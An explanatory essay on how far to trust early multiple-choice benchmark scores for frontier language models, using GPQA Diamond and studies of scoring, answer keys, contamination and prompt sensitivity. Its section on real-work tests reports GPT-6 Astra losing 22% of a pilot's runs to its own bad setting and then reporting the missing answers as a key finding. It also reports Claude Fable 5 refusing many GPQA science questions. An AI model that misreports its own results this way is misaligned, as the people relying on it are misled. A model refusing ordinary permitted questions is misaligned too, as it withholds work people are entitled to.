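# How far to trust early multiple-choice benchmark results for new frontier language models

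## How a multiple-choice score is produced and published

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that people use to compare AI systems. In a multiple-choice benchmark, each question comes with a short list of possible answers, and a model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. When a company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose language models of its time), such scores appear within hours or days. They come from the company itself, organisations that specialise in testing models, and individual users.

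Multiple-choice tests are popular largely because they are easy to mark automatically. A model can word a correct answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the "Key Problem" of the field. Giving the model four options avoids the problem, because a few lines of code can check whether the letter it chose matches the correct one.

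### GPQA Diamond

A widely used example is GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and seven colleagues released in November 2023. GPQA's main set has 448 four-option questions, written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry and designed so that a web search would not give the answer away. Other experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, even with free use of the web and an average of over half an hour per question.

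Diamond is a subset of 198 of these questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The 65% and 34% figures therefore apply to the full set, though many pages, including Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, print them beside Diamond scores. The original experiment can't give unbiased figures for Diamond, because the checkers' answers determined which questions were included. For *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions afresh, and it has since quoted an expert baseline of 70%.

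The choice between 65% and 70% no longer matters much for frontier models. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Scores that high leave little room to tell the best models apart, which evaluators call saturation. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models and keeps its *GPQA Diamond* page as an archive. R&D World reported in June 2026 that Anthropic planned to stop publishing its own GPQA Diamond results.

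### From the question file to the percentage

In one GPQA question, two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the test-taker must choose the energy difference that would let an experimenter tell them apart. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A short-lived state's energy is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by its lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, this uncertainty is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only the 10⁻⁴ option exceeds it.

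The benchmark supplies the question, one correct answer and three wrong ones. The testing software orders the four options and labels them A to D, so the correct letter depends on the software. For example, the correct answer, 10⁻⁴, comes first in the *GPQA* version in Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-made tests, but last, as option D, in the version that Meincke, Mollick and colleagues used in *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025).

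Next the software inserts the question into a prompt template, the fixed text used with every question. The template on the Inspect Evals page has an instruction to reply with only the word "ANSWER", a colon and a letter. Other libraries use different wording, and several prompt the model to reason step by step before answering.

To test a commercial model, the evaluator's program then sends the finished prompt over the internet to the provider, the company whose servers run the model. It uses an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The request also includes a few settings. These are the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word, a cap on the length of the reply and, for many recent models, a reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. The reply may be a single letter or several paragraphs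 that end in one.

Answer extraction means finding the chosen letter in each written reply, which would be tedious to do by hand for 198 replies. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, notes that GPQA Diamond software typically uses regular expressions, which search the reply for a pattern such as "Answer:" followed by a letter. Under Epoch AI's rules, a reply in the wrong format gets no credit, even if its physics is sound.

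To mark an answer, the software compares the extracted letter with the answer key, which lists the options the benchmark counts as correct, and records a 1 for a match or a 0 otherwise. A model that reasons well but makes a mistake in its last line gets the same 0 as one that guesses wrong.

The score is the average of those ones and zeros. With 198 questions, each is worth about half a percentage point. In December 2025 Inspect Evals published a single run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7%, or 142 right answers. Evaluators who run the set several times average over all the replies. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes five attempts at each question, so the score is an average over 990 replies.

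A score also depends on how missing replies are counted. In the Inspect Evals run, Gemini 3 Pro had finished 197 of the 198 questions after 70 minutes. Leaving the last question out of the average instead of marking it wrong would change the score by at most about half a percentage point. If a provider's servers reject dozens of requests, as can happen with a new model, the same choice may determine the result.

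### Written replies and log-likelihood

All of this assumes that the model writes a reply. In log-likelihood scoring it writes nothing. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software attaches each option to the prompt in turn and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens:

log P(answer | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

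The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two ways to score an answer option: by the probability of its letter alone, or by the probability of its full text. Using the letter is simpler. Using the full text tends to favor short answers, because each further token multiplies the probability by another number below one. For example, if a two-token answer has a probability of 0.5 at each token and a four-token answer has 0.6 at each, the products are 0.25 and 0.13. The short answer scores higher on the product, but the long one scores higher on the per-token average. Biderman and colleagues list several adjustments for length, such as dividing by the number of tokens or bytes, and the same model can get different scores under each.

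New commercial models are mostly scored on their written replies, because log-likelihood scoring needs the model's probabilities and many providers do not expose them. For this reason, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) used log-likelihood scoring for models whose weights anyone can download and written replies for closed ones. Log-likelihood scoring also best suits models straight out of pretraining, the first stage of training on raw text, which are poor at following instructions about answer format. It does not let a model work through a problem before answering, which is a serious handicap on questions like GPQA's.

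An early score for a closed frontier model is almost certainly based on the model's written replies. A small open model may have been scored another way, so a difference between their scores could reflect the scoring methods as much as the models. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which the two methods gave different results on multiple-choice tests.

### Chance level and the correction for guessing

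A program that picks letters at random will get about a quarter of four-option questions right, or 49 to 50 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond. This is the chance level: 1/k for k options. A raw score of 40% is thus less impressive than it looks, and there is a standard way to rescale it so that guessing comes out at zero and perfection at one:

corrected score = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 85% on four-option questions becomes (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 80%. The formula assumes that a model knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. With k options per question, its average score is then p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives the corrected score. On GPQA, the correction lowers the experts' score from 65% to 53%, the skilled non-experts' from 34% to 12%, and GPT-4's from 39% to 19%.

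The formula is too simple to take literally. Someone who can always rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two will score 50%. The formula credits them with knowing a third of the answers, when they actually have partial knowledge of every question and know none of the answers outright. A tempting wrong option can also pull scores below chance.

The correction for guessing is most useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. A raw score of 85% becomes 77.5% on the three-option questions of CompMath-MCQ and 83.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options. The correction doesn't change how models rank on the same test. On a four-option test, it increases both the gaps between scores and their chance error by a third. Inspect Evals uses plain accuracy, and it is safest to assume that any published percentage is uncorrected unless its publisher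 says otherwise.

A model can also score below the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, and two small models from the French company Mistral did about as badly. All three had failed to follow the required answer format. A score well below chance is a reason to check the extraction step before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Who publishes early scores

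A model's developer is usually the first to publish its scores. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, its announcement included a table comparing the two with rival models, and most large developers do something similar. Scores also appear in technical papers and on the download pages for open models. Epoch AI drew on all of these sources when it collected developers' own GPQA Diamond figures. Published results often omit details of the set-up. Epoch AI complains that those who run benchmarks often leave out the prompt and the temperature, which makes it hard to work out why two scores differ.

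Developers have an interest in how well their models score. Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as advertisements and say that developers in effect "grade their own homework". They also concede that the people who trained a model have had it longest and tend to know best how to get good answers from it. A developer's score is therefore more likely to flatter the model than to result from a badly run test.

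A further problem is that developers report different benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Developers had created 36 of the benchmarks, wholly or in part, and tested their own models on them. GPQA Diamond was one of the few widely used benchmarks, ranking second in popularity overall and first among Western developers.

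The 63.2% figure is easy to overinterpret because it is a share of benchmarks, most of them obscure, not of the rows in a typical release table, where the popular tests recur. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, so two models may have more results in common than their announcements suggest. Still, most people read the announcement in the first hours, and they can't compare a result in it that no rival reports.

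Independent evaluators fill part of that gap by running the same tests in the same way on everyone's models, and they generally disclose far more. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the number of questions and repeats, the response type and the scoring rule for each test in its main index, and includes a section for prompt templates and extraction patterns. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. It publishes its code, a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) and logs showing each reply and how the software marked it.

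The way refusals are scored can change how one reads a result. When Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5, the model declined to answer many of the science questions. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives its GPQA Diamond score as 93.18% when an older Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a wrong answer. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the scoring rule to interpret either one.

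Individuals and small teams make up the rest, and they can be fast. Inspect Evals starts the whole test with one typed command, and the single run of GPT-5.1 on all 198 questions took two minutes and six seconds. A post may give only a model's name and a percentage, but Meincke and colleagues, a team of four based at the Wharton business school, printed their prompts, stated their temperature and put each question to each model 100 times under every prompt. Even small teams can therefore be expected to report more than a score, though most people won't pay for 19,800 replies per prompt and model.

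A preliminary result is a score that someone publishes soon after a model's release, before anyone else has checked or repeated it. It also tends to lack repeated runs, full disclosure or both. Full disclosure means reporting enough for a stranger to redo the test: the exact model and its settings, the provider, the prompt template, the rule for extracting answers, the number of runs and what happened to missing replies. Some researchers want to standardise this reporting. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a common record format with fields for who produced a result, which model they tested and whether they used a hosted API or ran the model themselves.

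By this definition, a developer's table is as preliminary on release day as a stranger's post. A result can also be strong in one respect and weak in another. The Inspect Evals figures of December 2025 come with standard errors and public code that anyone could rerun, but each figure comes from a single pass through the questions.

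## Choosing questions that can support the claim

People use early benchmark scores to support claims of very different strength. Four are common, and each is harder to support than the one before:

1. This model, in this set-up, got this share of these questions right.
2. It beats another model on these questions.
3. It has the knowledge or skill that the questions ask for.
4. It will do well in practice.

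The claim that a model answered a certain share of questions correctly needs only an accurate account of the run, but it isn't always obvious which model answered. When Artificial Analysis ran its index on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, flagged questions went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions from tests such as GPQA, so a GPQA score from such a run reflects both models.

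To show that one model beats another, an evaluator has to give both the same questions under the same conditions, and the gap has to be bigger than chance or faulty questions could produce. A claim about knowledge or skill also requires ruling out other ways of scoring well, such as remembering the test or picking up clues from the options. The model should do about as well on new questions from the same field, and when it has no options to choose from. A claim about performance in practice requires results from real work, or from tasks that closely resemble it.

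How far a benchmark result can be trusted depends largely on the questions the evaluator chooses before running anything. More runs reduce the random error in a score, but a fault in the questions affects every run.

### Options that give the answer away

In some tests, a model can find the right option without seeing the question. The usual check is to show the model only the options and see whether it scores above chance. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, did this with 11,990 four-option questions for aspiring appeal-court judges in Ukraine. A state commission had published the questions with the official answers.

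One multiple-choice question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is to "perform minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong options is to "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code, so a reader who knows the code can reject the second without seeing the question.

Ovcharov first showed a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the options alone, in random order, eight times per question. It picked the official answer 38.3% of the time. Its successes were concentrated in a minority of the questions, with 1,419 answered correctly all eight times, where guessing would produce fewer than one. Simple strategies don't explain this, since always choosing the longest option would score 27.8% and searching the full text of Ukrainian legislation for each option did worse than chance. Ovcharov's explanation is that the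 right option tends to sound the most like real law.

Removing the questions that one model can answer blind can leave many that a stronger model can still answer blind. Ovcharov dropped the questions that Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of eight blind attempts and kept 8,128, on which Haiku's blind score fell to 20.4%. GPT-5.6, a much stronger model that had played no part in the filtering, still scored 51.5% blind on the remaining questions.

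A blind score needs correcting because many models favour certain letters. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 29.2%, which looks better than chance, but it chose A 92% of the time and A was the right answer to 29% of the questions. For each model, Ovcharov calculated the score its letter preferences alone would produce and subtracted that from its blind score.

| Model | Blind score | Expected from letter habits | Excess (points) |
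|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |

Leaving aside Haiku, none of the other 13 models Ovcharov tested on the filtered set had an excess above 3.1 points. Leaky options therefore raise scores, and they can help the strongest models most.

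It is harder to say how much they add to an ordinary score. GPT-5.6 got 95.8% on a sample of the filtered questions when shown them in full, but it would presumably have known many of those answers anyway. Recognising real law also takes legal knowledge, so a Ukrainian lawyer shown only the options might do well too, though Ovcharov had no human comparison. The finding weakens the claim that GPT-5.6 can reason from a legal question to an answer more than it weakens the claim that the model knows Ukrainian law.

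Rewriting the wrong options did not work either. Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. On about 200 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's blind score dropped from 38.6% to 16.8%. That is so far below chance that the options still gave away information about the answer, since a test-taker could do well by avoiding whichever one looked most plausible.

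A different style of question did work. LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams, has 1,655 four-option questions that list several statements and then offer options such as "i and iii". Those options mean nothing without the question, and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% when they couldn't see it. When they could, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%.

Ovcharov did not test GPQA Diamond. The options in its question about quantum states are just four energies, which reveal little about the answer. The options in other GPQA questions may reveal more. In one worked example from the prompt that Vals AI used, they are full sentences about chemical compounds. An evaluator can measure how much the options reveal with one extra run of 198 one-letter replies.

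### Contamination

The Ukrainian questions and answers had been public since July 2024, so the strong models might have memorized them. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises the score without a matching gain in ability.

To look for it, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the model to reproduce it word for word. Examiners make up the wrong options, so a model cannot derive their exact wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests that some of the material was in their training data. Neither model was noticeably better at answering those questions blind, but so few questions qualified that the margins of error on that comparison are wide.

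Ovcharov also ran GPT-4o, whose training cutoff (the date its training data ends) is reportedly before the questions came out. Its excess was only 1.2 points. We would expect this if memory explained the newer models' larger excess, but GPT-4o is also much weaker, so the difference could come from ability instead. Ovcharov had no frontier-level model with an older training cutoff, which would have settled the matter.

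A probe like this can reveal contamination but can't rule it out, since a model may have absorbed an answer without being able to recite the page it came from. Questions written after the training cutoff give much better protection. A newly released professional or entrance exam, such as the LSAT for American law schools, can work if its questions are new. The evaluator needs to compare the exam's date with the model's training cutoff, not its release date, because the two can be far apart. The GPT-4o version in Ovcharov's study dates from November 2024, about a year after its reported cutoff. A new exam gives this protection only briefly, since the next generation of models may have trained on it.

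Another option is to keep the questions private. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test material in its index to 40%, to make the index harder for developers to game. But outsiders can't check private questions or their answer key. The questions also reach the provider's servers every time someone runs the test, so their privacy depends on how the provider handles that data.

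GPQA has none of this protection, as it has been public since 2023. A model released in 2026 may well have seen its questions, and a high score alone can't show whether it did. The same uncertainty applies to MMLU-Pro. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 90.1% on that benchmark and names contamination as one possible reason for scores that high.

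### Wrong answer keys

Leaky options and contamination inflate a model's score, while a wrong answer key usually lowers it. When the key is wrong, a model loses a mark for giving the true answer and gains one for making the same mistake as the question's author, and strong models lose more marks this way than they gain.

The NYU group that created GPQA Diamond wrote that probably between 74% and 100% of its questions are objectively correct. Two experts had checked each question, but experts can agree with the question's writer for the wrong reason. LabIndex, a site that tracks benchmarks, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, which would be about 16 of the 198.

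The best scores put some limit on how flawed the answer key can be. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, so it missed about seven questions per run. If the key were plainly wrong on 16 questions, the model must have given the key's wrong answer on at least nine of them, through memory, luck or the same error as the question's author. More likely, many of the "invalid" questions are ambiguous, and a good model can still guess which answer the author intended.

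*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses statistics to look for questions on which weak models answer roughly at random while strong ones converge on an option that the answer key marks wrong. It found six among the 165 Diamond questions it analysed (3.6%), but these are only suspected errors. The paper treats the GPQA keys as correct because only specialists could overrule them, and it notes that GPQA's wrong options were designed to be tempting.

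The evidence of errors is firmer for MMLU, an older four-option test covering 57 academic subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports that experts re-examined thousands of MMLU questions from all 57 subjects and estimated that about 6.5% contain errors. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models describe their own reasoning honestly, treats errors in MMLU's answer key as a known problem and GPQA Diamond as substantially cleaner.

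The most practical way to find bad questions combines statistics with human judgement. Models that do well on the whole test should do better on a sound question than models that do badly. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes flagging the questions that break this pattern, asking a language model to judge each one against the official key, and having human experts review the verdicts. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, 84% of the questions the method flagged across nine popular benchmarks had demonstrable flaws. That figure doesn't show how many flawed questions the method missed.

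An individual evaluator is unlikely to have experts on hand, but someone else may already have reviewed the benchmark. Epoch AI now reviews benchmarks and publishes a grade for each. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that one benchmark was graded "Verified" and three were graded "Flawed", while there was too little information to decide on four others.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a medical study, gives a better idea of how much wrong answer keys matter. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the keys of 612 questions, most of which had either split the four leading models or been answered wrongly by all twelve models in the study. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the official answers, examined every objection, and 125 held up. This doesn't give an error rate for the whole test, because the sample was mostly these disputed or missed questions. Removing the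 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking, though two versions of DeepSeek V4 that had tied at 86.83% ended up 0.3 points apart.

The same audit shows the risk of letting models vote on the answer key. On 94 of the questions that no model got right, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same option, which the key marked as wrong. The objection to the key held up in only 59 of those cases. Agreement among models is a good reason to check a question, but the official answer stood in more than a third of these cases. The auditor was also a language model and may share some of the other models' mistakes.

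### Saturation and the gaps near the top

The ranking in the medical study held up partly because most of the models' scores were far enough apart, but the top scores on GPQA Diamond are too close together. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3%, the same model with another reasoning-effort setting second at 96.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash third at 95.3%.

The top scores are even closer together in the archived Vals AI table, last updated on 1 September. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45%, and the first 21 models are within 3.8 points of each other, which is seven or eight questions. Vals AI reports 94.44% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost a point below the Artificial Analysis figure. The two evaluators' results for the same model differ by more than the 0.75 points between first and third place in the Vals AI table.

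Unlike the other faults, saturation does not raise or lower a score. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026 because of saturation, and now lists both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy evaluations on its methodology page. None of the nine tests in the current index is multiple-choice.

GPQA Diamond is still useful. Epoch AI includes it in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from 59 benchmarks. The test also separates weaker models well, with scores in the Vals AI table as low as 27%, so someone testing a new small model can learn a lot from it. A harder test is better for comparing two frontier models.

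Wrong answer keys make the crowding at the top worse. *Lie to Me* argues that they do not affect comparisons, because every model faces the same errors. To see when this holds, suppose that six of the 198 Diamond questions (3%) have wrong keys and the other 192 are sound.

- Model A gets 190 of the sound questions right. It also gives the true answer to all six faulty ones and gets no credit for them. Its score is 190/198, or 96.0%.
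- Model B gets 187 of the sound questions right. On four of the faulty ones it picks the option in the key, perhaps because it saw the answers in training. Its score is 191/198, or 96.5%.

Model A actually answered 196 questions correctly (99.0%) and model B answered 189 (95.5%), but A's real lead of 3.5 points has become a deficit of half a point.

In general, let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m the rate at which it matches the wrong keys. Then:

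score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

gap between A and B = (1 − e) × (a_A − a_B) + e × (m_A − m_B)

If both models match the wrong keys equally often, the last term is zero and the errors shrink the gap by only 3%. *Lie to Me* is right in that case. If one model matches them more often than the other, the errors can move the gap by up to e, here three points, in either direction. That hardly matters when comparing models at 60% and 80%, but it could reorder most of the models at the top of GPQA Diamond.

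The three-point shift is a worst case. In the medical study, removing the bad questions raised every model's score by two to three points, so the errors changed the gaps between models by about a point at most. But even one point is more than the gap between first and third place at Vals AI. A sensible rule for such a test is to ignore any gap smaller than the plausible share of questions with wrong answer keys, unless someone has looked at the individual questions on which the two models differ. Two models near the top rarely differ on more than a couple of dozen questions, which a person who knows the subject can check in an afternoon.

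### Multiple choice against free answers

Despite these faults, people still use multiple-choice tests, partly because automatic marking is cheap. It let Ovcharov, working alone, put more than 8,000 questions to 13 models in a single round of testing. The tests also make models easier to compare. Vals AI's table has 138 models, all marked against the same answer key.

The best argument for multiple choice is that free answers can be marked very badly. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked models' answers to several physics benchmarks. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they blamed the benchmark or the grading for 148 of the 152 cases they audited, and the model for the other four. Removing the flawed questions and correcting the marking raised scores by an average of 46 percentage points. On two of the three benchmarks, most of the errors came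 from graders that applied fixed rules.

Those errors also hid a difference between models. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 originally scored 47.28% and 47.03%. After correction they scored 78.66% and 75.65%, which widened the gap from 0.25 to about 3 points.

Multiple choice avoids most grading errors of this kind, but its questions and answer keys can still be faulty, as they can in free-answer tests. Epoch AI reports that the first version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard maths problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in tiers 1 to 3 and 40% of those in tier 4. Even the more pessimistic estimates of GPQA Diamond's error rate are below these figures.

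The objection to multiple-choice questions is that a model can choose the right option without knowing the answer. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote each of 11,842 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU, as a true/false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open question. Each version had three wordings and counted as solved if a model got at least two of them right.

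Models often solved a question in one format and failed it in another. GLM4-9B, a small open model, solved only 12% of the questions in all four formats. Training it on a mixture of formats raised this to almost 20%. Training on multiple-choice questions alone mainly improved its multiple-choice score and left its consistency across formats about the same. A developer can therefore raise an early multiple-choice score without making the model better at answering questions the way people actually ask them.

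Liu and colleagues used GLM4 and Llama 3.1 models, which are far from the frontier, so their figures are little evidence of how large the gap is for a model like GPT-6 Astra. Written answers are also harder to mark than multiple-choice ones. The study used a panel of three language models to mark them, and in a check of 200 replies the automatic marking agreed with human markers 95.3% of the time. The disagreement of nearly 5% is larger than the spread in scores among the top 21 models in Vals AI's GPQA Diamond results.

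Multiple choice is one of the best ways to rank models quickly, provided that the questions are sound and hard enough. To support a claim about what a model knows, the evaluator should also ask some of the questions without options. Fifty open answers that a specialist marks by hand will show whether the model's success depends on having four options to choose from, though they won't give a precise score.

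### From a score to performance in practice

A model that has the knowledge may still be unable to use it on a job. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested both knowledge and the ability to use it in April 2026, when it assessed two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. It ran four question-and-answer tests of advanced biology, some asking the model to select every correct option and others asking for a written answer, which made them harder to guess than ordinary multiple choice. The model scored between 52% and 65%, beating every human expert except one who had answered only two questions on one of the tests.

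SecureBio also ran agentic tests, in which the model works through a task in several steps with software tools. The results were strong but less conclusive. On three tasks that combine biology and programming, the model beat the median expert but not the best earlier results from other models. It sometimes made simple mistakes, such as submitting a program with faulty indentation. On a nine-part protein-design workflow, it refused so often that SecureBio had few usable attempts.

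SecureBio's assessment shows that the knowledge scores could not have predicted the results on the tasks. The model refused almost none of the questions on three of the four knowledge tests and about 5% on the other, so there was no sign of its refusals on the tasks. The assessment does not prove that knowledge fails to turn into practical skill, largely because the refusals reflect what the model was willing to do rather than what it could do.

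Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them tasks from its own staff's work and marking the output by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met those standards. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. If an average over dozens of benchmarks can miss a difference that large, so can a single multiple-choice score.

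An average can also hide differences between fields. Lee broke down the index for two slightly older models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 was three points ahead in software engineering. Someone using the overall scores to choose a model for programming would have picked the wrong one.

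The 17-point gap also needs some caution. An earlier round in October had only 11 tasks, so failing two outright would lower a model's average by 18 points. In that round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which nearly tied on the index, also tied on the tasks, both averaging 65%. The index has some value as a guide to practice, but one can't rely on it to compare any particular pair of models.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the items on the marking sheet, not that the model can do 65% of the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had handed it in. Models tended to pass the easier items and fail the ones that required judgement.

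In one of the failures, Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest GPQA Diamond score on the Artificial Analysis page, to run a small pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their reply length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

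## Prompt wording and answer extraction

People who run multiple-choice tests have to word the instructions and write the rule that extracts the model's answers. Two evaluators who do this differently are running different tests, even if both call theirs GPQA Diamond. They can also mistake the effect of a bad choice for a finding. A similar mistake occurred in GPT-6 Astra's pilot, where 22% of runs were lost to a badly chosen setting and the loss was mistaken for a finding.

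### Four versions of GPQA Diamond

GPQA came with code for running it, but according to Epoch AI, evaluators no longer use that code and instead rebuild the test inside larger software libraries. Epoch AI compared four of these libraries, each with its own prompt template and default temperature. Some also send a system message, a general instruction that comes before the question.

| Software | What the template asks for | System message | Default temperature |
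|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | The correct answer, with step-by-step thinking; no set answer format | None | 0.0 (models reached by API) |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line with "Answer:" and a letter | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | A final answer given as A, B, C or D; the instruction follows the question | None | 1.0 |
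| Groq's openbench | Same as simple-evals, without the request to think step by step | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Two of the four come from the same company but differ in wording, instruction placement and temperature. EleutherAI's template doesn't specify how the model should present its choice, so the extraction step must handle whatever format the model uses.

Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant with only 198 questions, and scores varied about as much when the set-up stayed the same.

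This doesn't prove that the template has no effect. Six points is about 12 questions, and with that much noise, a template that lowered the model's score by two points would be too small an effect to detect. Epoch AI also observes that the GPQA Diamond scores developers report match those from independent runs, which is more reassuring. If templates moved scores by ten points, someone would probably have noticed. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt usually has a small effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like this one, but that this was not always the case.

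### Large effects in older models

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public ranking of open models noticed that LLaMA-65B, then one of the best, had a much lower MMLU score there than in its developer's paper. The company's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation software. On the same questions, LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the code from MMLU's creators, 63.7% with Stanford's HELM library and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness.

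The prompts barely differed. HELM put "Question:" before each question, and the harness did the same but also added "Choices:" and left out a line naming the subject. The scoring methods differed much more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM had the model write a letter, and the harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. The harness differed from the other two in both its prompt and its scoring, so the comparison doesn't strictly separate the two effects, but the scoring method is the more likely cause of a 15-point drop.

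The choice of software also changed the ranking. LLaMA-65B beat another open model, Falcon-40B, by 6.6 points in HELM but lost to it by 3.9 in the harness. EleutherAI's volunteers later changed the harness to match the original code. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM tried to settle such disputes by running the major models itself, publishing all prompts and replies, and comparing the results with those developers had reported. It still had to make an exception to its standard prompt for the Claude models.

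The best-known evidence that formatting alone affects scores comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only details that carry no meaning, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage", and kept the instructions and worked examples the same. For each of 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the spread between the best and worst scores.

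The median spread across ten formats was 7.5 points. The largest, the usually quoted 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, is a worst case among many combinations of model, task and format, and an ordinary change of template is unlikely to have nearly as large an effect. The median is harder to dismiss, and if anything it understates the full spread, because only ten formats were tested.

A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. Using the same template for every model therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

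Sclar and colleagues mostly scored the models by the probabilities they assigned to the answer options, as the harness did. Early scores for closed frontier models normally come from written replies, so we can infer little about them from the size of these effects.

### Whether the wording or the marking is to blame

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that most of this apparent sensitivity comes from how evaluators mark answers. They said that a model often gives the same answer under different prompts but expresses it differently, and a rigid scoring method recognises only some of the versions.

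The study tested seven models on six benchmarks, three of them multiple-choice: GPQA Diamond and two sets of easier science questions, ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA. The 12 prompt templates, written with help from GPT-4o, varied the instruction, labelled the options with letters or numbers, and asked for the answer in different forms. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random word choice should have had little effect.

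The four open models were scored on the multiple-choice questions in two ways. One used log-likelihood. In the other, the model wrote a reply and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

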